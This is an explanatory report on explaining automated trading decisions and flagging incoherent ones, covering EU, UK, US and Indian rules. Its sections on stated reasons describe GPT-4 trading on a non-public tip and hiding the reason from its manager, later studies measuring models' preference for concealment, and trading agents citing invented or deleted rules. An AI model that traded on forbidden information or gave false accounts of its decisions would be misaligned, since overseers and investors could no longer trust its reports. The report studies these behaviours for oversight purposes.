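# Explaining automated trading decisions and flagging those that do not make sense

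## How automated trading decisions are made and explained

Automated trading is the use of software to choose, size, time or route orders in a financial market. The software ranges from a few lines of code that split a large order into small ones to language models that propose purchases based on the news. Many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, according to *AI in Trading* (2026) by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets. Here, a decision means one choice by a trading system to place, size, change, cancel or withhold an order.

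When software makes an odd trade, somebody has to find the reason in its code, its fitted parameters or text it produced. An explanation lets people who did not make the decision rely on it or challenge it. It can also expose an order that makes no sense even though it breaks no limit. People who work on the problem disagree about where to look. Some would have the system generate an explanation, and some would derive one from the model's mathematics. Others would monitor only the orders, or keep records detailed enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened.

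### From data to fill

Take a small fictional system that trades one company's shares. Each morning it reads three numbers: momentum (how strongly the price has been rising), news (how favourable the latest headlines are) and value (how cheap the share is relative to the company's earnings). The three vary independently of one another, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system computes

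score = 0.5 × momentum + 0.8 × news + 0.3 × value

and trades 1,000 shares per point, buying when the score is positive and selling when it is negative. Today momentum is -1, news is +2 and value is -0.5. The score is -0.5 + 1.6 - 0.15 = 0.95, so the system buys 950 shares.

That purchase passes through the same stages as almost any automated trade. Prices, headlines and company accounts are the data. The score is the signal, a number representing a view of where the price will go. The target position is the number of shares the system aims to hold based on the signal. This system starts the day with no shares, so its target is 950. The order is the instruction sent to the market, with a quantity, a price and often a schedule for splitting it into pieces. The fill is the resulting trade, which can be smaller than the order or at a worse price.

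A pre-trade control automatically checks the order before it leaves the firm. Here the control is a limit of 5,000 shares, and the order for 950 is well within it. The score has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.64 + 0.09), or about 0.99, so the limit is roughly five standard deviations from the mean. It would stop an order caused by a mistyped quantity or a badly broken data feed, but hardly any that the model produces on an ordinary day.

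The firm also uses a language model to write a sentence about every order. Today's sentence states that momentum and value support the purchase. The news item later proves false.

Real desks have more parts. FMSB describes an illustrative currency dealer that streams buying and selling prices to clients. Language models turn news, central bank data and analyst reports into sentiment signals. Other models forecast prices, compare the dealer's positions with its risk appetite and estimate what each trade will cost. Execution algorithms then choose how, where and when to trade, and limits on position, size and price come last. Explaining one order from such a desk means explaining each of these steps, and a step that works correctly will still pass on a bad number from the step before it.

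### Where the logic lies

How hard an automated trading decision is to explain depends largely on where its logic is. In a rule-based system, the logic is in code that a person wrote. A rule such as "Sell if the price closes 3% below its 20-day average" more or less explains the trade it triggers, and anyone with the code and the prices can check that it fired correctly. Rules can interact in ways that nobody planned, but anyone with the code can still read every step.

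The logic of a predictive model is contained in numbers fitted to past data. The scoring model above, with its three visible weights, is about the simplest case. A regression with forty inputs is still readable with patience. A deep neural network is mostly unreadable because the effect of one input depends on the values of all the others, but someone can still compare its forecast with the price that followed.

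Reinforcement learning can produce trading decisions without a forecast. The system tries actions, often in a simulated market, receives a numerical reward (for low trading costs, say) and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. In this way it learns a policy, which maps market conditions to actions. If the policy waits ten minutes before selling, the developers can point to the reward they chose, and perhaps to similar situations in training where waiting led to a higher reward. But they can't determine from either which feature of the market that morning caused the wait.

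A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads data, calls tools and proposes or places orders. Its logic lies in the model's billions of weights, its prompt and its stored memory. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing oversight of trading software rests on three assumptions that such agents break: someone has written the logic down, the system's state is the firm's own book of positions, and a validated version does the same thing every time it receives the same inputs. An agent produces free text instead of written logic. Its state can include beliefs carried over from earlier sessions, and it may decide differently on a second run. If the model is hosted, its vendor can also update it after the firm has validated it.

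Some agents are less opaque because they only write formulas for trading signals, which a person can inspect and test before a conventional system trades on them. Agents that trade directly cause much of the difficulty because they combine the least readable logic of the four kinds with the most readable explanations, producing fluent reasons on request.

### What desks and public contests run in late 2026

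Institutional trading ordinarily uses written rules and predictive models. FMSB finds AI most often in modules that feed a larger system, such as price forecasts and measures of liquidity (how easily a desk can trade without moving the price). Reinforcement learning is used more directly in trading. In FMSB's currency example, it tunes execution and client prices, though the example doesn't show how many firms do this. Language models are used less directly, partly because they are too slow for a desk that quotes prices continuously. As of February 2026, FMSB was not aware of any firm using generative AI in direct trading.

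The best numbers come from Britain. In October, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published a survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (Turner, 2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents. About 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, at most 9% expected to let agents execute trades or do similarly sensitive work, such as starting payments. The respondents included insurers and other firms for which trading may be a sideline, so the share among specialist trading firms could well be higher.

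JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news item that draws on a Financial Times report. They are experimenting with it, though. Eight JPMorgan agents beat both the bank's own rules-based model and the traditional mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026). These were simulations of past years, and a language model may have learned in training how those years turned out. Ren and colleagues cite a test in which trading agents lost 51 to 62% of their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, once the test period ran past the end of the training data. Human traders call agentic traders "a long way off" and point to the risk of rogue agents, according to St. Clair's *Agentic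 traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026).

In Alpha Arena, a public contest run by the American research lab Nof1, leading models trade real money without human intervention. It has held two seasons, according to 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Autonomous trading may become common in cryptocurrency sooner than in banking. Alex Svanevik, head of the blockchain analytics company Nansen, predicts in Ang's *Who's trading your crypto?* (2026) that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028.

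What researchers know about the reasons that trading agents generate for their decisions comes mostly from contests and laboratory tests. But most institutional orders probably still come from rules and predictive models, which produce no reasons unless someone adds a component to write them.

### Explaining a model and explaining one trade

A risk committee approving the fictional scoring model would want to know what generally drives its score. Because the inputs are independent, the variance of the score can be divided exactly among them. News accounts for 65% (0.64 out of 0.98), momentum for 26% and value for 9%. This breakdown explains the model well but is a poor guide to any single trade. On a day when momentum is +3, news is +0.1 and value is 0, the system buys 1,580 shares, of which momentum contributes 1,500 and news only 80.

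For today's order, news contributed +1,600 shares, momentum -500 and value -150. These numbers are a faithful explanation, meaning that they match what produced the decision. The language model's sentence is plausible but not faithful, because momentum and value both pushed towards selling. Analysts often justify purchases by momentum and value, so a reader who knows only that the system bought 950 shares has no reason to doubt the sentence.

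The difference starts to cost money when the news item proves false. A trader who has the three contributions sees immediately that the order depended on the headline, while one who has only the sentence would conclude that the headline played no part and leave the position alone.

A faithful explanation does not show that a decision was sound. "News was +2 and carries a weight of 0.8" faithfully explains a purchase that was based on a falsehood. Faithfulness is also easy to check in this example, because the formula is visible and the component that writes the reason is separate from the one that makes the decision. In a language-model agent, the same network may produce both the trade and the reason, and there is no three-term sum to check the reason against. Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own reasoning at the bottom of their scale of evidence, level with what auditors call a management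 representation, which is a company's statement about itself.

### Who needs an explanation, and how soon

The trader who oversees the system needs an explanation within seconds or minutes, while stopping the unfilled part of the order would still help. An explanation as short as "It was the news, not momentum" may be enough. A risk officer, who works independently of the desk, can often wait until the end of the day but needs to know how many other orders rest on the same headline.

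An auditor may examine a trading decision months after it was made, when the firm no longer holds the position and the model may have changed. The auditor has to establish what information the system had at the time without relying on the people or the agent responsible. Supervisors, the officials who examine firms for a regulator, may come even later and want to compare many systems at once. Ren and colleagues find that most studies of trading agents concern development, backtesting or validation, and that almost none address audit, incident review or supervisory examination.

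One explanation rarely suits everyone. The three contributions to the 950-share order are quick to compute and would satisfy the trader, but an auditor can do little with them unless the firm also kept the inputs and weights.

### Decisions that make no sense

An incoherent decision is one that conflicts with its own stated reason, its inputs, the system's other decisions or its mandate (the written limits and aims within which the system may act). In the fictional system the four kinds would look like this:

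1. Conflict with the stated reason. Today's purchase is a case. On momentum and value alone the score would have been -0.65, and the system would have sold 650 shares.
2. Conflict with the inputs. All three inputs stand at +1, which gives a score of 1.6, and the system sells 1,600 shares. A reversed sign somewhere in the code would do it.
3. Conflict with other decisions. The system buys 950 shares for one account and, on the same inputs, sells 950 for another account with the same mandate and holdings.
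4. Conflict with the mandate. The mandate calls for a smaller holding in this company by the end of the month, and the system keeps buying.

All of these orders would pass the 5,000-share limit, so catching them requires a flag, which is a mark on an individual decision that causes it to be checked, delayed or sent to a person.

The false headline does not appear in the list because the purchase followed correctly from the system's inputs, one of which was false. Comparing the order with the score cannot reveal that error, so someone has to check the headline itself. A conflict between an order and its stated reason also doesn't prove that the order was bad, since the trade may be sound and only the explanation wrong. Somebody still has to investigate, because a bad order and a bad explanation look the same from the outside.

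A sensible trading decision can still lose money. A signal that picks the right direction 55% of the time can be valuable over many trades, but it will pick the wrong one about 45 times in every hundred, even if nothing is wrong with any of those decisions. Flagging every loss would send all 45 to a reviewer, after the money was gone. It would also miss incoherent orders that happened to make money, as today's purchase would if the whole market rose that afternoon. Ren and colleagues describe a test called DeepFund in which only one of nine models made money over 24 trading days, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 6.9%. Those results alone cannot show which of the eight losing models traded incoherently, or whether the profitable one did.

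## What the rules require for each order

None of the main trading rules in the EU, the UK, the US or India requires a firm to record why it placed a particular automated order. A regulator can usually find out which firm or algorithm placed the order, when and at what price. It can also require the firm to test its algorithms, monitor them while they trade and keep staff who broadly understand them. An investigator who later asks why an order was placed has to rely on whatever records the firm happened to keep.

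Most of the binding rules predate trading agents built on language models. Much of what financial supervisors have since published about AI in trading is guidance, which can influence an inspection but creates no new legal duty.

### What an EU order leaves behind

The EU's main law on securities markets is MiFID II, a 2014 directive. The details are in European Commission regulations that bind firms directly, several of them called regulatory technical standards (RTS). Under these rules, information about an algorithm's order can appear in the firm's own records, the trading venue's records and a report to the authorities.

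An annex to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) lists 16 items that a firm must keep in its own records for client orders and decisions to deal, and another 40 for processing the order and the resulting transaction. The items include the trader or algorithm responsible for the investment decision, the price, the quantity and the exact time, but not the reason for the decision. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets out a form of 63 fields for firms that use high-frequency techniques, which must keep the entries for five years. Two of those fields take open-ended text, but one is for the client's instructions and the other for what the firm and the venue tell each other about handling the order.

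The venue keeps its own record under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2016), or RTS 24. For every order, including those that never trade, it must record which person or algorithm made the investment decision and which is responsible for execution. According to the recitals to RTS 24, authorities need such data to detect market abuse and should be able to reconstruct the order book, the queue of buying and selling orders at each price. An investigator can use these data to work out why an order was filled at 10:14 rather than 10:12, because that follows from its place in the queue, but not why the firm sent the order.

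The firm sends the report to the authorities only if the order results in a trade. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2016), or RTS 22, has one field for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the one that handled execution. The firm must give each algorithm a designation that is unique to that set of code or trading strategy and never reuse it for another. The recitals again cite market abuse, since an algorithm may be responsible for it and supervisors need to be able to identify that algorithm's trades.

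How much such an identifier explains depends on whether anyone can read the logic it refers to. For the fictional scoring model, that logic is three weights, which explain the order to anyone who also has the inputs. For an agent built on a hosted language model, the identifier may not even show which version of the model was used. RTS 22 does not settle whether a vendor's update creates a new "set of code" when the firm has not changed its own software, so a firm could in good faith use one identifier for two models that would have produced different trades on the same morning.

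The field for the investment decision also holds only one name. If an agent proposes a purchase and a trader approves it with a click, the report names either the trader or the algorithm, and its reader cannot tell that both took part. RTS 22 expressly covers a mixture of person and algorithm only for execution. A newer EU rule for cryptoasset firms, reproduced in Springlex's *RTS on record keeping* (2025), covers it for the investment decision too.

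A decision to do nothing leaves no record in any of the three places. If a system should have sold on bad news but did not, there is no order for the exchange to record and no trade to report, so an outsider cannot distinguish it from a system that was switched off.

### What the firm must know about its system

Article 17 of MiFID II requires firms to test their trading systems fully and monitor them properly. A firm must also notify the authorities that it trades by algorithm, and they may require it to describe the nature of its strategies. The firm could fairly describe the fictional system by writing "We buy shares with good news, rising prices and low valuations", but this would leave out the fact that two of the three inputs weighed against buying on the morning in question.

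RTS 6 turns Article 17 into procedures. Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must have a method for ensuring that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". The firm must also set limits on the price, value and number of orders, and someone designated by senior management must authorise the launch. For each material change to the software, the firm must record when it was made, who made it, who approved it and what kind of change it was.

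The firm must assess and validate its algorithms once a year. The risk management function writes the report, internal audit checks it and senior management approves it. The assessment must consider, where applicable, the inputs the algorithms rely on and the exceptions in their rules. A thorough report on the fictional model might well show that news affects its score most, but it would cover the 950-share order only as one of hundreds.

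Compliance staff must have "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate, which is easy for a three-term sum but may be hard for a deep network. RTS 6 also requires that risk and compliance staff have enough authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms, but only where the trading causes disorder in the market or raises suspicions of abuse, so the requirement does not cover an order that merely makes no sense.

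The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor the algorithm for signs of disorderly trading while it trades. Their systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event and help staff identify "unanticipated trading activities". An incoherent decision could well count as unanticipated. But if a firm's alerts respond only to size, price and the number of messages, a purchase of 950 shares will not trigger them. To catch it, the firm would have to work out independently what its system should do with that morning's inputs. RTS 6 allows this but does not require it.

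RTS 6 comes closest to requiring a judgement on an individual order when that order breaks a limit. If a pre-trade control has blocked an order that the firm still wants to send, the risk management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. At the fictional firm, someone would have to authorise an order for 5,001 shares, but the order for 950 shares, based on a false headline, would pass the control without anyone's authorisation.

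Firms must also be able to "read, replay and analyse" past orders and transactions when they look for market manipulation. This replay shows what the firm sent to the market. To rerun the algorithm and check whether it makes the same decision, a firm would need the original inputs and the exact version of the model, which RTS 6 does not require it to keep.

The reason for an order can matter in law if the order looks manipulative, though most orders never raise the question. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a firm whose order sent misleading signals to the market has a defence if it can show that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. A firm can show its reasons more easily if it recorded them at the time than if it has to reconstruct them.

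### EU guidance on AI, and why the AI Act adds little

RTS 6 does not mention AI. On 26 February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, tried to fill part of that gap with a briefing for the national authorities that inspect trading firms. ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding. According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, firms do not have to explain why they depart from it. CMS still advises them to take it seriously as a sign of what supervisors expect.

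*Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by another law firm, Macfarlanes, gives a fuller account. ESMA expects firms to consider their use of AI in the annual self-assessment, and it extends the duty of general understanding to how AI affects an algorithm's decisions. This is probably the nearest that EU guidance on trading comes to requiring explainability, but it still concerns the system as a whole. If a language model produced the fictional system's news score, a compliance officer could satisfy ESMA by knowing that the model rates headlines by how favourable they are to the company, without being able to explain why it gave today's headline a +2.

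ESMA also takes a broad view of what counts as algorithmic trading. Machine-learning signals can fall within the definition if they influence the terms of an order, even when a person has to authorise the order before it goes out. Adding a human approval step therefore doesn't by itself take an agent outside the rules. RTS 6 does exempt algorithms from its testing requirements if people execute their orders by non-automated means.

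The briefing covers vendor updates better than RTS 22 does. A firm must test its algorithms again after a material change, which ESMA describes as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Small changes can add up to a material one. An update to a hosted language model would seem to qualify, provided the vendor tells the firm about it. The firm remains solely responsible in any case, and Macfarlanes advises firms to secure enough access to third-party algorithms in their contracts.

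ESMA also expects firms to document how and why they set their pre-trade controls, using quantitative data. When they do so, they should consider the risks of signals from neural networks, reinforcement learning and generative AI. ESMA therefore expects a written rationale for the 5,000-share limit, but not for the purchase of 950 shares.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not list trading as a "high-risk" use, although the act seems a more natural place for a duty to explain. Its heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which it identifies largely through a list of uses that can harm people's safety or rights. The financial uses on that list are assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. Leaving trading out makes some sense, because a person refused a loan is clearly harmed and has an interest in the reason, whereas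 a badly reasoned share purchase mostly costs the firm and its investors money. The omission is not necessarily permanent, as Macfarlanes notes ESMA's point that the definition of high risk is subject to annual review.

The act's logging rules apply only to systems classified as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can also ask for an explanation of the system's part in them. Neither the logging rules nor the right to an explanation applies to a trading algorithm. If it counts as an AI system, it may still have to meet some transparency requirements, but those concern matters such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. A firm that logs a trading agent's inputs and reasoning text (the intermediate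 text that a language model writes before its answer) does so because it wants the log or needs it for some other purpose.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the EU's trading regulations when it left the EU. The FCA's Handbook includes RTS 6 and the duty to name the algorithm behind a trade, which appears under the heading *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of how trading firms were meeting RTS 6, but the review added no rules. So, as in the EU, a firm must identify the algorithm behind each order but need not record a reason.

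In November 2026 the FCA set out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms on a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Firms have to work out which of these activities need the FCA's authorisation. A product may need it at launch or come to need it as the product evolves.

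The FCA has also reminded firms that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when an agent does the work, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. This could improve explanations, because a senior manager who may have to answer personally for an agent's orders has good reason to want more on file than an identifier. But how much a firm keeps depends on how cautious the manager is, so one firm may keep everything the agent read while another keeps a one-line summary.

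### The United States

American brokers that send orders to an exchange must follow Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), known as the market access rule. Their controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule applies to each order, but it does not cover a modest purchase made for a bad reason.

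Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep the basic record of each order for three years. That record includes the order's terms, account, time and price. The rule also covers communications about the broker's business, including internal ones, so a broker might have to keep a message in which an agent explains an order to a trader. No one has to write such a message, however, and a cautious firm might decide it is safer if its agents write nothing.

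In its 2026 oversight report, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, warned that the outcomes of an AI agent's multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace or explain. It suggested that firms consider how to track what their agents do and decide. The report does not create new requirements.

Banks have separate guidance on models. In April, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based programs with no such theory behind them. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are novel and changing quickly.

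The guidance therefore covers a price forecast from a neural network, but not a hand-written stop-loss rule or a language-model agent. The fictional score, with its three terms, may also be too simple to qualify. Leaving out agents is more of a problem than leaving out simple rules, which does little harm. Under the footnote, banks are still expected to use their own risk management to determine suitable controls for anything outside the guidance. A parallel bulletin from the OCC (2026), the regulator of national banks, excludes the same systems. In July the agencies were still planning to ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

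For the models it covers, SR 26-2 mentions interpretability measures as one way to judge whether a model is sound when its theoretical construction is hard to evaluate. These measures are optional and concern the model, so a bank could follow the guidance closely and still have no explanation for an individual order. A bank does not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, but supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

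### India's white boxes and black boxes

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) makes its requirements depend on whether users can see an algorithm's logic. Its circular of 4 February 2025, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, covers algorithms that retail investors use through their brokers. A white-box algorithm has disclosed logic that users can understand and replicate. If users don't know the logic and can't replicate it, the algorithm is a black box. The circular is binding, and after several delays SEBI applied it to all brokers from 1 April 2026.

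The duties for each order are the same for both kinds. Every algorithmic order carries an identifier from the exchange, which establishes an audit trail and lets the exchange halt all orders from a faulty algorithm. The broker also needs the exchange's approval for each algorithm and for any change to it.

The provider of a black-box algorithm must also register as a research analyst, maintain a detailed research report on the algorithm and confirm to the exchange that the report exists. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again and maintain a new report. In a set of answers to brokers (NSE, 2025), India's National Stock Exchange adds that research analysts who want to deploy a black-box algorithm must first become algorithm providers, and that providers' algorithms must run on the broker's own server.

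SEBI's distinction depends on what the user knows, so the fictional score is a white box if the provider gives customers the formula and a black box if it keeps the weights secret. A language-model agent would be a black box almost regardless of what the provider disclosed, because publishing billions of weights does not make its rules understandable. The duty to register again after a change in logic also fits such an agent badly. The circular does not specify whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a change, and on a strict reading the provider would have to register the agent again after every update.

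A customer with a white-box algorithm can work out the reason for any order, given that day's inputs. In that respect India goes further than the EU, which gives customers no general right to an algorithm's logic. A customer with a black-box algorithm gets less explanation, despite needing it more. The research report is about the algorithm, not particular orders, and the circular requires the provider to confirm that it has the report, not to show it to the customer.

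### The 950-share order on file

Suppose that the fictional firm is an EU investment firm trading with its own money on an exchange. Its file on the 950-share order would contain the following:

| Question | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Who or what decided? | The designation of the scoring algorithm |
| Who or what executed the order? | The designation of the execution algorithm, or the trader |
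| What did the firm order? | A purchase of 950 shares, with the share's code, the price and the type of order |
| When? | The exact times of the decision and of the order's submission |
| What happened next? | Every change, cancellation and fill, in sequence |

The exchange would keep its own record of the order, including its place in the queue, and the authorities would receive a report of the trade. The firm would separately keep its latest validation report and a log of who last changed the software and who approved the change.

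The rules do not require the file to include the three inputs, the contribution of each input or the score of 0.95. They also do not require it to mention the headline or to state that momentum and value support the purchase. The weights could be missing too, because the firm must record the nature of a material change but does not necessarily have to keep a copy of the old formula.

Even an investigator who obtains the formula cannot tell from it and the order alone whether news played any part, because a momentum of +1.9 with the other two inputs at zero would also produce an order for 950 shares. The investigator might be able to recalculate momentum from past prices and value from the company's accounts, if the firm's exact definitions have survived. With momentum at -1 and value at -0.5, the missing news score must be (0.95 + 0.5 + 0.15) / 0.8, which is 2. This score shows that the language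 model's sentence was wrong, but it does not identify the headline behind the score or establish that it was the false one. The method works only because the formula is a simple sum with one unknown, so it cannot be used on a language-model agent, which has no such equation.

These rules barely cover the explanatory sentence itself. According to Macfarlanes, ESMA defines an algorithm as a set of instructions that determines at least one parameter of an order. The language model that writes the firm's explanations determines none, so the duties to test and validate trading algorithms do not appear to apply to it. The firm could delete the sentence that same evening and still have every item the annexes list.

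## The case for a stated reason with every trade

A firm can go beyond the rules and refuse any order that its agent submits without a reason. One argument for this is that pre-trade controls, which check an order's size and price, can miss an order placed for a forbidden or mistaken reason.

### Orders that pass every limit

Suppose three agents each buy 950 shares of the same company at the market price. The first has read a favourable public headline. The second has read a banker's message about an unannounced takeover, so its purchase is probably illegal. The third has applied a rule that is not in its mandate. Because the three orders are identical, a limit on the number of shares cannot separate the sound order from the other two. A limit of 5,000 would allow all three, and a limit of 900 would block all three.

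Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) operated DX Terminal Pro, a platform on which language-model agents traded cryptocurrency tokens with their users' money for 21 days in early 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* reports that in tests before the launch, 57% of the agents' sell decisions cited rules that nobody had written, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The platform had hard limits on the size of each trade and on how far its price could slip, but a sale that cites an invented rule can satisfy all of them. The operators found the problem by reading the agents' reasoning text. They removed law-like wording from the prompt and added that earlier decisions were not precedents, and the share fell to 3%. Such counts relied partly on another language model to label samples of the text, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the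 drop is too large for labelling errors alone to explain.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), the same team's later record of two fleets of agents, describes an agent that took 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy whose text someone had deleted. The agent was still citing the strategy three weeks later. Without the citation, those positions would have looked like any other agent's.

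### An insider trade and the report that hid it

In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn tested what happens when the reason for a trade is one the trader is not allowed to act on. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an investment manager under pressure to perform at a fictional firm. The model received a tip about a merger that was not yet public, could trade on it, and later had to report the trade to its manager. The prompt did not tell the model to lie.

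Ren and colleagues report that GPT-4 traded on the tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason from Amy. They then kept the market opportunity and the pressure the same but varied the instructions, from permissive or profit-oriented to strongly discouraging illegal trading. The rate of insider trading changed substantially, and under the strongest prohibition it fell close to zero but did not reach it. Ren and colleagues point out that an auditor relying on the report to Amy would have accepted a false account.

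Supporters of stated reasons can use this result, even though it shows an agent giving a false one. If Alpha has to list its inputs before it trades and names the tip, the compliance staff can block the order. If it leaves the tip out, the firm can compare the false list with the messages Alpha received. A report that arrives after the trade comes too late for the firm to stop it.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, rebuilt the scenario with two models newer than GPT-4, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In this version, Alpha had already made the trade, and the question was whether non-public information had reached Alpha before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer before it answered, but did not measure how often the models would trade illegally.

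Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points stronger when Amy had not yet heard about the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger. These differences depended heavily on the wording of the question, at 59 and 25 points with positive framing but only 8 points and 1 point with negative framing. The direction was the same throughout, but the averages are not reliable estimates for a real trading desk. If the direction holds there too, a firm might get more honest reasons by telling its agents that reviewers can already see everything they have read.

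Shkolnikov objects to treating the 2023 result as evidence of GPT-4's own intent, since the researchers supplied the role and the objective. In the newer experiment, giving the models a tactic as well as a motive to conceal made a large difference. Explicitly telling them to attribute the trade to public analysis raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The distinction matters to whoever writes the prompts, because a careless prompt could supply the motive or even the tactic, but it matters less to Amy, who receives a false report either way.

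### Reasons written before and after the order

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Reasoning written before an order can therefore influence the order. If the model writes a report afterwards, the order is already part of the text, and the model can fit a reason to it. Such a report can look like reasoning written beforehand.

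Shkolnikov demonstrated the difference with a guessing game in which models had to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When later asked for their choice, they gave answers spread across all ten options. Every run had reached exactly the same state by the time of the question, so no particular choice existed yet. Once an answer had entered the conversation, the models' later preference followed it in about 99% of cases, and their explanations followed it too. But when the conversation already contained both a choice and a reason for it, the models repeated that reason.

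A trader who asks an agent in the afternoon why it bought in the morning may get a reason that the model made up that afternoon. If the agent has to record its reason before placing the order, nobody can have fitted that reason to later prices. The recorded reason may still not be faithful, since something it doesn't mention could have driven the trade.

Reasoning text can also reveal things nobody thought to ask about. In the simulated asset market of *Machine Spirits* (2026), a keyword search of the agents' written justifications showed that Gemini-3-Flash was using knowledge missing from its prompt. The same search found nothing for GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, yet all three recognised the experiment or its main result when asked directly. A forbidden input in the text is therefore a good reason to hold an order, but not finding one is only weak evidence that the agent didn't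 use any.

### What a usable reason contains

"Momentum and value support the purchase", the sentence that the fictional firm's language model wrote about its 950 shares, is false. It would be of little use even if it were true, because it predicts nothing that anyone could check. A usable reason has six parts:

| Part | Reason for the 950-share order |
|---|---|
| Claim | Good news outweighs weak momentum and a high valuation, so the share will do better than the market |
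| Cited inputs | Momentum -1, news +2, value -0.5, with the headline, its source and its time of arrival |
| Expected effect | The share beats the market by at least 1% over five trading days |
| Confidence | 55% that this happens |
| Exit condition | Sell after five trading days, or at once if the price falls 3% |
| What would prove it wrong | The headline proves false, or the news score drops below 0.81 |

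The 0.81 comes from the scoring formula. With momentum and value unchanged, a news score of 0.8125 makes the total exactly zero, and any lower score would make the system sell. The false headline is now easy to deal with, because anyone who reads the reason can see that the purchase relied on that headline and is not justified without it.

The last two rows cover different cases. The price could fall 3% because the whole market fell, even though the headline was true, and an exit condition would limit the loss. The price could also rise even though the headline was false, and only the test of the claim itself would detect that.

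Such a test needs a date or a sample size, or the agent can always wait for better numbers. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes a prediction that ended under a refutation clause its agent had registered in advance. The clause set the verdict for the first count that included at least 20 cases. This happened once, on one platform, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show that it works in general. The paper also hypothesizes that agents will refute their own predictions less often when they have more at stake. If that is right, a trading firm should have separate software check the condition.

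### Alpha Arena's order format

Alpha Arena, the public contest run by Nof1, already requires most of these parts. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, which ran until 3 November 2025. Six models received $10,000 each: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max. They traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. Every two to three minutes, each model received the same kind of prompt, which contained prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news.

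With each trade, a model had to supply a short justification, a confidence score between 0 and 1 and an exit plan. The plan contained a profit target, a stop loss (a price at which to close a losing trade) and an invalidation condition (a signal, named in advance, that voids the plan). Nof1 added these fields while developing the prompt and reports that they improved performance.

In the example Nof1 published, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 with 20x leverage, so its own money covered a twentieth of the position. The target was $111,000 and the stop was $106,361. The plan would be void if the relative strength index (RSI), a 0-to-100 momentum indicator, fell below 40 on four-hour data. The model kept the position through 443 further evaluations over almost 16 hours, until the price crossed the target and the position closed automatically.

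The justification cites numbers, so a reader can check it against the prompt. The short-term RSI of 62.5 is correct. The "recovery from oversold" is doubtful, since traders usually call a market oversold when the RSI is below 30, and the lowest four-hour RSI in the prompt was 35.8. The justification also describes bitcoin as breaking out upwards, although the price had been higher 12 minutes earlier. The trade made money despite these weaknesses in its justification.

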